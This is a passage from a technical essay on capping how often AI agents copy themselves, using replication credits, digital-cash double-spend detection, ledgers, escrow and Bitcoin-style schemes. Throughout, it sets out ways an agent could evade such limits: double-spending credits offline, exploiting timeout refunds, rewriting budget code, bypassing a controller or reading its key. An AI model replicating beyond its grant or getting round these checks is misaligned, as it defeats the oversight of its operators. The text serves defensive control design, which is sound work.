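A token dispenser has an unusual advantage for agents that copy themselves, because a copied dispenser produces the same serial numbers as the original and so adds no new credits. Suppose the issuer gives A a dispenser with 8 tokens, numbered 0 to 7, for a single period. A could spend token 7 on creating B, let B inherit the whole dispenser, and agree with B that A will use tokens 0 to 3 and B will use 4 to 6. Neither agent has to delete any tokens, and if both spend the same one, its serial number appears twice. But since A and B share a key, nobody can tell from the evidence which of them broke the agreement.

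A renewable allowance of two births a day lets one dispenser authorize 730 births a year. A split replication budget is a fixed total, so the issuer would have to make one period last as long as the grant. Verifiers would also have to agree on the current period, because otherwise a holder could get extra tokens by giving different verifiers different dates.

Camenisch and colleagues also allow for accidents, such as a sensor that restarts and forgets it has already reported. In one version of their scheme, the verifier detects every reuse but learns the holder's identity only after a set number of them. The same allowance could protect an agent that crashes halfway through replicating, but it could also protect one that cheats and stays below the threshold.

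### Passing credits down the generations

In a long lineage, a credit may pass through many agents before one of them uses it. Chaum and Pedersen proved in *Transferred Cash Grows in Size* (1993) that an anonymous coin must get longer with every offline transfer if the bank is to identify whoever spent it twice.

If every holder in a chain secretly spends the same coin a second time, the bank must be able to identify each culprit by comparing the coin at the end of the chain with that holder's second version. A second version on its own reveals nothing about who spent it, so the coin at the end of the chain must contain the missing information for every holder. If identifying one holder takes k bits, n transfers add about n·k bits. The minimum is about half that if the holders' anonymity only has to withstand a bank with limited computing power.

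For replication credits, the growth is manageable. Thirty bits can distinguish a billion holders, so 20 generations need at least 600 bits, or 75 bytes. Practical schemes add a full record of each transfer, but even at 20 kilobytes per transfer, 20 generations take 400 kilobytes, which is tiny compared with the weights of a large AI model. The chain also can't have more generations than the grant has credits, because each replication uses one.

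Registration is a bigger obstacle. In the transfer method that Chaum and Pedersen describe, the recipient must already have a blank form from the bank, which is signed but worth nothing and has the recipient's identity hidden inside. A child born offline has never contacted the issuer, so it has no such form. Its parent could collect blank forms for future children along with the grant, but the parent would then know the secrets in those forms. The issuer could therefore trace a fraud to the family but not reliably to the member that committed it.

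*Methodology for Digital Money based on General Cryptographic Tools* (D'Amiano and Di Crescenzo) avoids the growth by giving up anonymity between payer and recipient. Each holder signs a statement naming the next one, and the recipient keeps it. When the bank finds a double-spend, it asks everyone who has held the coin for the statement they received, then follows the two trails back to the holder where they meet. The coins are also trees, and a holder can pass on a whole branch for the recipient to divide again. This is probably the closest thing in digital cash to a parent sharing its budget with a child.

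But the method requires past holders to keep their records and respond to the bank. If a lineage has deleted some of its members, the bank may be unable to trace the double-spender. A replication credit should therefore carry its own history, even though that makes it longer.

### Whether identification deters

Identifying a double-spender does not undo the extra replications, so it limits replication only if the prospect of being caught deters the agent from cheating. Deterrence requires an identity that lasts until the records are compared, someone the issuer can punish, and a penalty that outweighs the gain. The records must also be compared before serious harm occurs.

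In *Online Cash Checks*, Chaum limits offline money to small payments for which "accountability after the fact" is enough. Larger payments need "prior restraint", where the bank checks the money before the shop accepts it. A shop that loses a few euros to a double-spender can recover them or write them off. An unauthorised agent is harder to treat as a small loss, because it may itself replicate.

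The identity in a double-spent credit may lead to many agents or to none, because the copy that spent it may have deleted itself while other copies with the same key keep running. A human customer usually still has the same name and address a month later. An agent's identity lasts only if the issuer has linked it to something the agent can't discard, such as the company that launched the lineage.

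Punishing the agent itself is also difficult. The issuer might switch it off, take away its remaining credits or seize any money it has, but whether these penalties would deter the agent depends on its goals. An agent with no interest in its own future would not mind being switched off.

Suppose the agent does respond to incentives. Cheating is unattractive if

q·L > G

where q is the chance of punishment, L is the loss if it comes and G is the gain from cheating. For an agent that simply wants as many copies of itself as possible, being switched off costs one copy. Even if punishment is certain, a fraud that leaves two extra copies running is worth it. An agent that cares about its own survival would have more to lose, unless it regards an identical copy elsewhere as survival.

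The delay before verifiers compare records matters most. Suppose the number of copies doubles every 2 hours and verifiers compare records every 24 hours. An agent that starts cheating just after one comparison has time for 12 doublings before the next, so one cheating agent can become 2^12 = 4,096 agents. In general, the number is 2^(T/d), where T is the time between comparisons and d is the doubling time.

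| Hours between comparisons | Doublings | Agents descended from one cheat, including itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 8 |
| 12 | 6 | 64 |
| 24 | 12 | 4,096 |
| 48 | 24 | 16,777,216 |

These figures assume that every copy keeps cheating and always finds a computer to run on and a verifier that has not yet seen its credit. Isolated verifiers may run out before the copies reach these numbers. If each verifier accepts a given credit only once, producing the 4,095 births in the 24-hour case from a grant of 8 credits requires at least 512 isolated verifiers.

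Jager warns that a longer gap gives a double-spender more time to profit and escape punishment, and that an attacker may cut devices off to lengthen it. With money, the loss grows with the number of shops the cheat can visit, but if agents double every two hours, extending the gap from 24 hours to 48 multiplies the worst case by another 4,096.

Central-bank researchers Guiraud, Tundis and Winstel (2026) are wary of relying on detection even for money. In *Perspectives on Objectives and Design Principles in Offline Payments with Central Bank Digital Currency*, they consider double-spending a structural risk of offline payments and recommend secure chips to guard against it.

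### Making the threat stronger

The issuer could punish the operator, the person or company responsible for the first agent, instead of the copy. Operators have names and assets, and the issuer could demand a deposit before granting any credits. A fine might not deter the agent, but it would give the operator a reason to supervise it. This seems the best response when a solvent company runs the agent and the legal system can reach the company. It does little about an agent that has escaped its operator's control. Jager points out that enforcement is uncertain when one party to an offline payment is abroad, and that a state may itself take part in double-spending.

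A host, meaning a company whose computers run the copies, has no way of knowing that a credit it accepts offline has been duplicated. If hosts are liable anyway, they will probably refuse offline credits or contact the issuer before starting a copy. That may be a good outcome, but it replaces detection after the fact with checking in advance.

Another option is to revoke the whole lineage's credits. Chaum and colleagues show how a bank can blacklist the other coins in a batch after the customer spends one of them twice. Camenisch and colleagues show how to calculate every serial number that a cheat's dispensers have produced or will produce. An agent that values its relatives might take the threat of revocation seriously.

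Revocation prevents only future births, and only at verifiers who have received the blacklist. In the 24-hour example, it would leave 4,096 agents running until somebody found and switched them off. Revocation also takes credits from honest relatives. If A cheats after the first birth, B loses its 3 credits, and a single malfunctioning copy could erase everyone's budget by spending one credit twice.

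Shortening the interval has a more predictable benefit. Comparing records every 12 hours instead of every 24 cuts the worst case in the table from 4,096 agents to 64. As the interval approaches zero, the verifier ends up consulting a shared record before every birth. Jager also suggests expiry dates and a limit on how many times money can change hands offline. An expiry date helps even if nobody compares records on time, because verifiers with correct clocks will refuse the old credit, but an honest agent that stays offline past the date loses its credits too.

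### False accusations

Accurate evidence matters more when the penalty is heavier. Non-frameability guarantees that nobody, including the issuer, can make an honest holder look like a double-spender.

The simple line does not prevent the issuer from framing A. Suppose the issuer knows that A's identity number is 42 and receives the honest record from Oslo, with challenge 3 and answer 93. It can calculate r = (93 − 42) / 3 = 17, invent a visit to Santiago with challenge 5 and answer 26, and accuse A of spending the credit twice. Chaum and colleagues acknowledge that their basic scheme has the same flaw, so its evidence would have no legal value.

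They fix this by adding secret random numbers to the customer's identity. At withdrawal the customer signs fingerprints of all the secrets, and the bank sees half of the secrets during its inspection. To prove fraud, the bank must produce at least one more than half, which it can do only if the customer spends a coin twice or the bank breaks the cryptography. In the line version, id could likewise be a secret key that the issuer has never seen. If the issuer can produce the key, that is evidence of a double-spend.

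Camenisch and colleagues distinguish two levels of protection. Under weak exculpability, nobody can accuse a holder who has never reused a token. Strong exculpability also protects a holder who has reused some tokens from being accused of reusing any others. This matters if the penalty depends on the number of extra births, since an agent that duplicated one credit should not be penalized for duplicating 4,000.

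All these guarantees assume that an honest holder keeps its secrets private, but an agent that copies its own files may give its copy those secrets. If B inherits A's key, B can spend A's credits again and the evidence will point to A. B should therefore generate a new key once it is running, and A should sign B's share of the credits over to that key. The issuer can then follow the signatures from B back to A and the operator without mistaking one agent for another.

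A new key does not protect B from its host, because whoever controls an ordinary computer can usually read the memory of programs running on it. A dishonest host could copy the key and double-spend in B's name. An operator facing a fine could plausibly blame the host, and the two conflicting records would not show whether this was true.

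## Keeping the balances in a ledger outside the agent

An agent that double-spends offline may have thousands of descendants before anyone compares the records. If the host checks a shared ledger before each replication, the second use of a credit fails immediately. The agent then no longer needs to carry its credits as files. It holds only the key to an account, and the ledger holds the balance, much as a bank holds the money behind a debit card.

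Each credit in such a ledger belongs only to whoever the ledger names, and only a new entry can change that. Copying the agent copies the account key but not the account. If A has 4 credits and makes an unauthorised copy of itself, the two programs can order 4 births between them, not 8. The ledger can't distinguish one program's orders from the other's, and the two may compete for the same credits, but it permits no more births than were granted.

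The ledger also limits the damage from a false report. When agents kept their own balances, A could report B dead and take back B's 3 credits while B went on using the same 3. If both accounts are in one ledger, the entry that adds 3 credits to A's account removes them from B's, so A can still steal from B but the lineage's total doesn't increase.

### One birth, step by step

Take the first birth from the earlier example, in which A has 8 credits and wants to give 3 to its child B.

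1. A sends the ledger a signed request with a unique request number, the size of B's share, a hash of the program to start and the name of the host.
2. The ledger checks A's signature and balance. In a single transaction it deducts 4 credits from A, counts one birth and opens an account for B with 3 credits.
3. The ledger signs a permit to start B once, on that host.
4. The host checks the permit, marks it as used and starts the program.
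5. B generates its own key. The host sends the public half to the ledger, and B can now use its 3 credits.

Agent A cannot falsify the split, because the ledger does the subtraction. It also cannot get a second child by repeating the request, because the ledger matches the request number to the earlier request and returns the original response.

The ledger has to debit the lineage's balance before it issues the permit to replicate. If it crashes between the two steps, the lineage has lost credits for a child that does not exist yet, which someone can correct later. If the permit came first, a crash could leave a child running without any credits having been debited for it.

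Step 2 has to be a single transaction because A may send several requests at the same time. Suppose A has 1 credit left and asks for three births at once. If the ledger checked the balance first and deducted the credit later, all three requests could pass before the first deduction.

### Budget systems for AI agents

Developers have faced this problem with money and with tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies count to measure usage. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) requires the budgets an agent gives its helpers to add up to no more than its own. Ye and Tan tested the rule with three agents that researched, analysed and reported on 50 topics, and found no violations.

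One agent still used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000 before the software halted it. The software can count the tokens used by a call to an AI model only when the call ends, so a single large call can exceed the limit. Replication credits don't have this problem, because every birth uses exactly one credit and the ledger can check the balance beforehand. The experiment is evidence that software can enforce the arithmetic of a split, but it did not include an agent that tried to cheat, so it didn't test whether that enforcement would withstand an attack.

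*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which AI agents overran their budgets, drawn from public reports on 21 open-source projects. In the most expensive case, a user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending. The catalogue shows that independent teams keep making the same mistakes, but it can't show how common these failures are, because Khan searched specifically for them. In a wider set of 110 cases, which includes feature requests and known gaps, 11 involve agents that delegate work to several others.

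Khan reproduced the delegation error in a small experiment. Three child agents shared a budget of 60 units, with a unit worth a thousandth of a cent. Each child expected its call to cost at most 31 units, checked that the budget could cover it, made the call and then recorded the actual cost of 23 units. All three checked before any had recorded a cost, so all three made their calls and together spent 69 units.

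| Version | Budget | Children that ran | Average spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, locked budget | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, locked budget | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

In the locked versions, a child reserves 31 units before its call, and no other child can access the budget while it does so. The last version had a low cost because its prompt was much shorter. The 30 runs of each version were nearly identical, so they show how the error happens but don't count as 30 independent tests.

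The two split versions use Khan's Rust budget object, mentioned earlier. Khan also translated the faulty Python program into Rust in three ways, and none of them compiled. The locked Python version stayed within its budget too, but only because its programmer remembered to use the lock.

The compiler rule does not constrain an agent that can change the program. Such an agent could edit the balance in memory, delete the rule from the source code and rebuild the program, or write a second program that uses the same access keys but has no budget. Khan accepts that code outside the checked program can bypass the limit. The rule would be more useful inside the ledger, where it could protect the operator from programming errors and the agent could not access the code.

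### When a reply goes missing

A ledger can add up and still allow too many replications. Zhu and Wang describe how this happens with a budget for two payments, one for each of two workers. The second worker makes its payment. The first sends its payment request too, but the reply gets lost. After a wait, the controlling software declares the first worker dead and refunds its unit. The second worker spends the refund, and then the first worker's original payment goes through, bringing the total to three payments on a budget for two.

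The same can happen when a ledger wrongly records a child as dead. Suppose A starts with 3 credits, creates B and gives it 1 credit. A uses its last credit to create C. B then orders a child, D, from a host in Santiago, and the connection fails after the host accepts the order but before it replies. The ledger receives no reply, records B as dead and returns B's credit to A, which uses it to create E. The host then finishes starting D. There have been 4 births on a grant of 3, but the ledger shows 3 credits and 3 births, because the refund removed D from the count.

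Nobody cheated in this example, but an agent could cause the same result on purpose. B could obtain a permit for D, stop answering, wait for the refund and then present the permit in Santiago.

A longer wait makes the mistake rarer but can't rule it out, because when it ends the ledger has the same information whether Santiago never received the order or has already carried it out.

#### Keeping uncertain credits on the books

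Zhu and Wang's solution is never to treat silence as proof that nothing happened. Their ledger puts every unit in one of six categories, and the total always equals the original grant:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

The categories would apply to births as follows.

| Category | Meaning for a replication credit |
|---|---|
| Available | An agent can spend it or give it to a child |
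| In transit | It has left one database but has not arrived in another |
| Reserved | The ledger has set it aside for a birth but has not yet issued the permit |
| Quarantined | The permit may have gone out, and the ledger does not know whether the birth happened |
| Committed | The host has confirmed the birth |
| Forfeited | The operator has given up on finding out what happened |

The earlier invariant, credits held plus births so far, covers the simple case where every birth is instant and certain, so every credit is either available or committed.

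Zhu and Wang prove the equation by treating a grant as a set of numbered units, all of which start as available. Every permitted step moves a unit from one category to another in a single transaction, so no step can change the total, and a crash mid-transaction leaves the unit where it was.

The equation alone would not have prevented the extra birth, because the faulty ledger also balanced. The protocol therefore also requires every real effect to correspond to exactly one charge, which no other effect may share. In the example, D had no charge because A had already spent its credit on E.

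Applied to B's order, the protocol would first reserve B's credit. It would then quarantine the credit and sign the permit in one transaction, and only after that would anyone send the permit to Santiago. From then on, the passage of time changes nothing. The credit leaves quarantine only in one of these ways:

- Santiago confirms with a signed receipt that D has started, and the credit becomes committed.
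- Santiago certifies that it never accepted the order and never will, and the credit becomes available again.
- The operator gives up waiting, and the credit is forfeited for good, even if a receipt turns up later.

Before Santiago can certify that it will never accept the order, it has to install a fence, a rule that rejects any new order with an outdated sequence number. B could then no longer use a permit it had been hiding. The ledger also needs the certificate because the fence does not cancel an order that Santiago has already accepted.

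Recovering the unspent credits of a child that really has died takes similar care if some of its orders may still be in transit. Every host that might accept those orders needs the fence, and the ledger has to settle each outstanding order and transfer before it releases the remaining credits to anyone. If one host never responds, the credits may stay locked indefinitely. That would annoy a business using a payment system, but it is probably the right way for a replication limit to fail, because it leaves the lineage too small rather than too large.

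#### Moving and pooling credits

If A's account is in an Oslo database and B's is in Santiago, no single transaction can change both. Oslo first removes the 3 credits from A's account and marks them as in transit, so that neither agent can spend them. The transfer has one decision record, which starts as "pending" and can change only once, to "accepted" or "cancelled". If Santiago doesn't respond, Oslo must not return the credits to A just because time has passed.

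Agents may also pool credits, for instance so that two siblings can fund one child. The ledger has to check that the two sets of numbered units don't overlap and then remove them from the old accounts. If it only added up the balances that the agents report, it could count the same credits twice. When Zhu and Wang deliberately weakened the checks in a model, so that it accepted old certificates and ignored overlaps, 4 units became 8.

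#### How well the protocol has held up

Zhu and Wang exhaustively checked a small version of the protocol, with two units of budget and two actors, and found no violation in any of its 16,592 distinct states. When they allowed refunds after a timeout, the checking software soon found a sequence of events that broke the rules. An exhaustive check of a small model is good at catching design errors like this one, but it does not cover larger systems or mistakes in the code.

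They also built a prototype with two processes and separate databases. Across ten test cases, they killed a process nine times at awkward moments, such as after an effect had happened but before the reply. An independent checking program found no violations, and it detected the timeout refund when they added it. Requests typically took about 10 milliseconds on one machine, which is negligible compared with the time it takes to copy a large AI model.

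The crash tests left out transfers between databases. In a split replication budget, such a transfer would happen whenever a child's account was in a different data centre from its parent's. The written proof and the small model include these transfers, but the prototype does not.

### A ledger in two places

If the only ledger goes offline, no agent can replicate. The operator could keep a second copy in another city, but the two copies may lose contact with each other. Suppose 1 credit is left when the connection between Oslo and Santiago fails. Each site reads a balance of 1, allows a birth and writes 0. When the connection returns, the two balances match, so comparing them does not reveal that the same credit was used for two births.

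The two sites are in the same position as the isolated verifiers described earlier, and the CAP theorem applies to them even if both databases are honest and reliable.

The remedy is the same too: if each credit is assigned to one site in advance, both sites can keep working. Database designers call this escrow, a method that Patrick O'Neil described in 1986. A later version, the bounded counter, also lets the sites move their allocations around. Each site i keeps a record of how many credits it has sent to each other site j, written R(i,j), and how many births it has allowed, written U(i). If S(i) is its starting allocation, the number of births it may still allow is

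S(i) + credits received from other sites − credits sent to other sites − U(i)

Say Oslo starts with 5 credits and Santiago with 3, and Santiago uses all 3. Oslo then sends Santiago 2 by setting R(Oslo, Santiago) to 2. Oslo has 5 − 2 = 3 left, and Santiago has 3 + 2 − 3 = 2. If the message arrives twice, nothing changes, because it contains the total sent so far, not an instruction to add 2. These totals only rise, so when two sites compare records, they can keep the larger number for each entry.

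A bounded counter also splits the budget, but among databases instead of agents, so it depends on the databases being honest. If Santiago reduced its own count of births from 3 to 0, it would have 3 more credits to spend.

Advance allocation also works poorly when credits are scarce. If the issuer spreads 8 credits over 50 data centres, at least 42 get none. An agent at one of those sites has to wait until the site can reach another with credits to spare. Giving busy sites more credits and moving credits before a planned loss of contact would both help, but a site that runs out during an outage has to refuse replication requests.

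### When the servers need to agree

An operator may also want to spread the ledger over several servers so that one faulty or dishonest server can't rewrite the balances. Many such systems, including Bitcoin, put every transaction into a single order. Getting independent servers to agree on that order is the problem of consensus, and it can be slow and complicated.

In 2019, Rachid Guerraoui and colleagues proved in *The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency* that transfers don't require consensus if each account has a single owner. Others can add to the balance, but only the owner can reduce it. If A has 4 credits and requests a birth, nothing that B and C do at the same moment can make A's balance too small. The servers don't have to establish whether A's request came before B's. They only need the order of A's own requests, which A can number itself.

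If A is dishonest, it might give the same number to two different orders. Suppose there are four servers, at most one is faulty, and an order takes effect once three servers have signed it. Any two groups of three have at least two servers in common, and at least one of those two is honest. An honest server signs only one order with a given number, so the two orders can't both get three signatures.

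Shared accounts are harder to implement than accounts with one owner. The consensus number of an object is the largest number of processes that can use it, together with ordinary shared memory, to agree on a choice even if some of them stop responding. Guerraoui and colleagues found that an account's consensus number equals its number of owners.

Two owners of a shared account can use it to reach agreement. If the account holds 4 credits and the first owner tries to withdraw 3 while the second tries to withdraw 2, only one withdrawal can succeed, because together they come to 5. Both owners can then read the balance, which is 1 if the first withdrawal succeeded and 2 if the second did. Building such an account is therefore at least as hard as building a system for two parties to reach agreement.

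An agent that copies itself along with its key turns a single-owner account into a shared one. Suppose two copies of A each send an order numbered 5, and two of the four servers sign one order while the remaining two sign the other. Neither order gets the three signatures it needs, and A's account may be stuck. The budget is safe because the conflict can't produce an extra birth, but even an honest agent could lose access to its credits through a copying accident. Giving B its own key and account at birth avoids this.

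A ledger without consensus is simpler, but it still doesn't work offline, because agent A has to reach three of the four servers before each birth.

### Who has to be trusted

Zhu and Wang do not trust the agent to report a balance, issue a refund or decide whether a birth has failed. Their guarantees depend on other parts of the system. For replication, those parts would be as follows.

| Trusted part | What it must do | What could happen if it fails |
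|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Create each grant only once and keep its signing key secret | Two grants of 8 allow 16 births, although the ledger balances for each |
| Store | Save every change and never return to an old state | Spent credits reappear |
| Gateway, probably the host | Start at most one copy per permit and report truthfully | The ledger refunds a birth that happened |
| Complete mediation | Leave no route to a new copy that avoids the gateway | An agent starts a copy without spending a credit |

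Automatic restarts complicate the gateway's task. Cloud platforms often start a replacement when a program stops responding. If the old program is still running, one permit has produced two agents. A host that enforces replication credits would have to make sure the first copy has stopped before starting the second.

Store operators can log each change with a hash of the previous log entry, so that later alterations become visible. But someone who controls the store could restore an old backup of both the balances and the log. Zhu and Wang recommend keeping a recent checkpoint somewhere the store's operator can't change it.

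Complete mediation depends on the whole system, so appointing one party cannot guarantee it. It is easier to achieve for payments, which have to go through a bank, than for replication, because an agent may copy itself to a computer whose owner has never heard of the ledger.

#### Human approval of every child

*FactGate* (Wu, 2026) limits how many distinct facts from a company's database an AI agent and its helpers can obtain for one task. A person must approve each helper before it can access the data. An approved helper draws on the same ledger as the agent and its other helpers, so adding helpers does not raise the limit.

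In FactGate, all descendants share this budget as one pool, and whoever asks first gets the data. A shared pool of replication credits would keep the total fixed just as well, but a child that replicated quickly could use up its relatives' credits, and no agent could replicate without contacting the ledger. FactGate also deducts nothing when someone asks for the same fact again, whereas a replication ledger would have to deduct credits for every copy, even identical ones.

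Wu's system also has a per-copy counter, which limits the requests each task can make (128 by default), including refused ones. A family of k tasks can therefore receive up to 128 × k refusals, each of which reveals a little about the data, and only the person approving the tasks keeps k small. If a person approves two separate root tasks, each gets its own ledger and the total capacity doubles. An issuer of replication credits would need a limit across all the grants it gives one operator, as well as a limit within each grant.

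Approving each birth by hand is practical for a grant of 8. For a grant of several thousand, the approvers would probably stop looking closely, and the total in the ledger would be the effective limit.

#### A sandbox for replication rules

The AI Replication Sandbox, a small open-source Python project, lets programs replicate without asking a person. According to its *Security Model*, a trusted controller signs a description of each new worker, including its parent, generation and computing limits. When the worker registers, the controller verifies the signature and limits the number of active workers, the number of generations and the time between replications. It also logs what it approves and refuses.

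This is close to the five-step birth above, but the main limit is on how many workers are active at once. When one leaves, another can take its place, so the limit does not cap the total number of births. The controller can also free places by removing workers from its register if they have sent no signal for a set time, such as 30 seconds. A worker that has only lost its connection may still be running when its replacement starts, in which case freeing its place is equivalent to Zhu and Wang's mistaken refund.

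The AI Replication Sandbox's *Threat Model & Limitations* assumes a "semi-trusted" agent, which may try to exceed its replication limit or avoid being shut down but lacks deep control of the machine. The project is a simulation for testing rules, and its controller and workers all run in one process. A worker can technically bypass the controller, and could presumably read the controller's secret key from their shared memory. The controller signs and checks descriptions with the same key, so a host given the key to check descriptions could also forge them. A real deployment would need to separate the workers from the controller and use public-key signatures.

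The ledger would also need permanent storage. The sandbox keeps its register in memory and loses it in a crash. This does little harm while the workers run in the same process, because they stop too. If the workers ran on other machines, they would survive the crash, and the restarted controller would count from zero again.

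## Public blockchains and why a conserved currency is not a closed replication budget

An outside ledger protects a replication budget only while its operator keeps honest records. A public blockchain has no single operator. Many computers, called nodes, each keep a copy of the ledger, and anyone may add a node. The best-known example is Bitcoin, a digital currency that started in 2009. Software agents can already hold bitcoins, rent servers with them and pass some on to their offspring. Bitcoin prevents double-spending well, but it isn't a replication budget because it doesn't limit how many copies an agent can make.

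### How Bitcoin rejects a second spend

Satoshi Nakamoto (a pseudonym) began *Bitcoin* (2008) with the problem that a valid signature doesn't rule out an earlier spend of the same coin. Only someone who knows about every transaction can rule that out. A bank could, but Nakamoto wanted a currency without one, so Bitcoin users announce every transaction to the whole network.

Bitcoin's ledger records outputs rather than account balances. Each output is an amount of money that the holder of a particular key may spend. A payment uses up one or more outputs and creates new ones. If agent A has an output of 8 coins and gives 3 to its child B, the transaction creates an output of 3 for B and one of 5 for A. Nodes then reject any later transaction that spends the output of 8 again.

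If A signs two conflicting payments, different nodes may receive them in different orders. Miners settle the order by gathering transactions into blocks. To add a block, a miner has to find a number that makes the block's hash start with enough zeros. This takes an enormous number of guesses, but anyone can check the answer by computing one hash. The difficulty adjusts so that a new block appears about every ten minutes, and the miner who finds it receives new coins. Each block contains the hash of the one before, so changing an old payment means redoing the work for its block and every later one. When two chains compete, nodes follow the longer one.

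A cheat can still try to replace recent blocks. Suppose A pays a host in Oslo to start a copy while secretly mining a second chain in which the same coins go back to A. If the secret chain becomes the longer one, the payment to the host disappears. The host can protect itself by waiting for confirmations, which are blocks added after the one containing the payment.

Let q be the attacker's share of the computing power and p = 1 − q the honest miners' share. If q is less than p, an attacker who is z blocks behind ever catches up with probability (q/p)^z. But while the honest miners add z blocks, the attacker has been mining too, and has found λ = z·q/p blocks on average. Nakamoto models that number, k, with a Poisson distribution, which gives

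P = 1 − Σ (λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!) · (1 − (q/p)^(z−k)), summed from k = 0 to z

For an attacker with 10% of the computing power and six confirmations, q/p is 1/9 and λ is 0.67. There is a 51% chance that the attacker has found no blocks, and the chance of catching up from six behind is then 1 in 531,441. Most of the risk comes from the rare cases where the attacker has already found several blocks. Altogether, P is 0.00024, or about 1 in 4,100.

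The wait grows quickly with the attacker's share of the computing power. To keep the risk below 1 in 1,000, Oslo needs 5 confirmations against an attacker with 10%, 24 against one with 30% and 340 against one with 45%. Waiting for 340 confirmations takes more than two days. An attacker with half or more always catches up eventually. Bitcoin's security therefore depends on the honest-majority assumption that honest miners have more computing power than any group of attackers working together.

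An agent that took over a data centre full of AI chips would gain little power to mine Bitcoin, because Bitcoin miners use chips built only for computing hashes. Smaller currencies are easier to attack. In 2018, attackers who controlled most of the computing power behind Bitcoin Gold double-spent about $18 million. A new chain just for replication credits would probably be at least as vulnerable.

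If Santiago's nodes lose contact with the rest of the network, A can also spend the same output on both sides of the break. When the connection returns, all nodes adopt the longer chain and drop the conflicting payment, but a copy of A that started in Santiago keeps running. Hosts there might notice the break because blocks would arrive more slowly. If they had a tenth of the world's mining power on their side, they would see a block about every 100 minutes instead of every ten.

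### Servers that pay for their offspring

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* describes EternalSeedBox, a system by Matei Dogariu and Johan Pouwelse in which rented servers rent and fund more servers. A seedbox is a server that shares files over the BitTorrent network, and these share openly licensed videos. The servers follow fixed rules and don't use a language model to make decisions.

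A person starts the first server. Every 12 hours, each server checks its Bitcoin wallet and the time left on its lease. If it has less than two days left, it sends its remaining money to the richest server it can find and lets the lease expire. If it has less than 30 days, it pays to extend the lease. It then works out whether it can afford a child server.

To pass the test, the parent must be able to pay its own rent for at least 60 × (1 + c) days after paying for the child, where c is an inherited trait called caution. For the first server c is 0.5, so it must have enough left for 90 days. The parent's wallet must also contain enough Bitcoin for the child's costs. The parent pays for the child's first 30 days and then gives it 40% of the remaining Bitcoin.

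If all the parent's money would pay for R days of rent, and small fees don't matter, the parent has this many days afterwards:

R − 30 − 0.4 × (R − 60) = 0.6R − 6

The parent can't share 60 of the days, which are the child's first 30 and another 30 for which the parent has already paid its own rent. To keep 90 days, the parent needs R to be at least 160. If R is exactly 160, the parent keeps 90 and its child starts with 70, so the split conserves the money.

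Dogariu and Pouwelse tested the system on a single workstation, with no paying customers. They ran the servers' real code, but with a private copy of the Bitcoin network and an imitation of SporeStack, the company that would rent out the servers. Each server was a container, a sealed-off compartment of the workstation, and a simulated day took about 22 seconds.

| | Run without income | Run with income |
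|---|---|---|
| Money at the start | €10,000 | About €1,000 |
| Simulated days | 153 | 510 |
| Births | 33 | 268 |
| Deaths | 33 | 190 |
| Why it ended | The money ran out | The workstation crashed |

In the run without income, all the births happened in the first 25 days, after which the servers gradually ran out of money for rent. In the other run, a program paid the servers an income set at ten times their rent, partly because the test network lost about half of these payments. The result shows that the replication code works when money is plentiful, not that sharing videos would pay for it. The workstation, rather than anything in Bitcoin, limited the population in this run. It could handle only about 60 servers reliably, so the experimenters stopped the income whenever the population reached 60 and restarted it at 40.

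Each child's caution differs slightly from its parent's. After day 200, the less cautious half of the servers reproduced about 50% faster than the rest while income was coming in, and died no faster when it stopped. A limit that each agent sets for itself may weaken over generations if descendants can alter it. The evidence is mixed, though, because the most cautious of three groups was the largest by day 450, with 43% of the servers.

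### Conserved coins and an open budget

Bitcoin stops a lineage from spending the same coin twice, so for its money

coins held + coins spent = coins at the start + earnings + gifts

whereas for a split replication budget

credits held + births so far = first grant

The money equation puts no limit on earnings and gifts, so the starting sum doesn't limit the lineage. In the two EternalSeedBox runs, for example, the lineage with an income began with a tenth of the other's money and had eight times as many births.

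Agents can receive large gifts. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in Bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet. It is less certain whether agents can earn a steady living. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. It also cites a 2025 benchmark in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to an acceptable standard, but agents have improved so much since then that this is now weak evidence. An agent could escape a limit based on money even without a steady living, because one good month could pay for many copies.

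Even without earnings or gifts, a fixed sum of money doesn't determine the number of copies. At €98 for 30 days, €10,000 buys 3,061 days of server time. The first run produced only 33 servers in total, largely because each parent kept a reserve of about 90 days, a rule that exists only in the servers' own code. Without the reserve, the same money could pay for 102 servers for 30 days each, and cheaper servers or shorter leases would allow more. A second copy on a server the agent already rents, or a copy on a computer it has broken into, may cost nothing.

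The rule is also easy to change from outside. Every server checks a public code repository once a minute and installs whatever is new without verifying a signature. Anyone who gained control of that repository could change the reserve or the 40% share for the whole fleet. Dogariu and Pouwelse list this as a known risk and plan to replace the update process with a voting system.

### Who holds the child's key

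In EternalSeedBox, the parent creates the child's wallet by generating a list of words from which the wallet's secret keys can be recalculated. It sends the list to the child and deletes its own copy. The deletion is meant to protect the child's money if someone later breaks into the parent. But nobody else can verify the deletion, because a parent that kept the list looks the same as one that deleted it until the parent uses the list.

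If the parent kept the private keys to the coins it gave its child, both agents control the same balance. This doesn't increase the total number of coins, but the parent can take back what it gave at any time, even if the ledger records those coins as the child's. If the coins were replication credits, nobody could rely on how the ledger divides them between parent and child.

B could instead generate its own key and send the parent only the public half, as in the birth procedure for a trusted ledger. This would work if the parent then had no access to B's machine. In EternalSeedBox, however, the parent installs B's software, and B's server accepts remote logins so that the parent can make repairs. A dishonest parent could therefore read the new key too.

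In some designs, all copies share a wallet on purpose. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes one in which the developer sets up the wallet and so can hinder further replication by withdrawing the money. This control is useful as long as the copies have no other source of funds.

### When the check on a split is faulty

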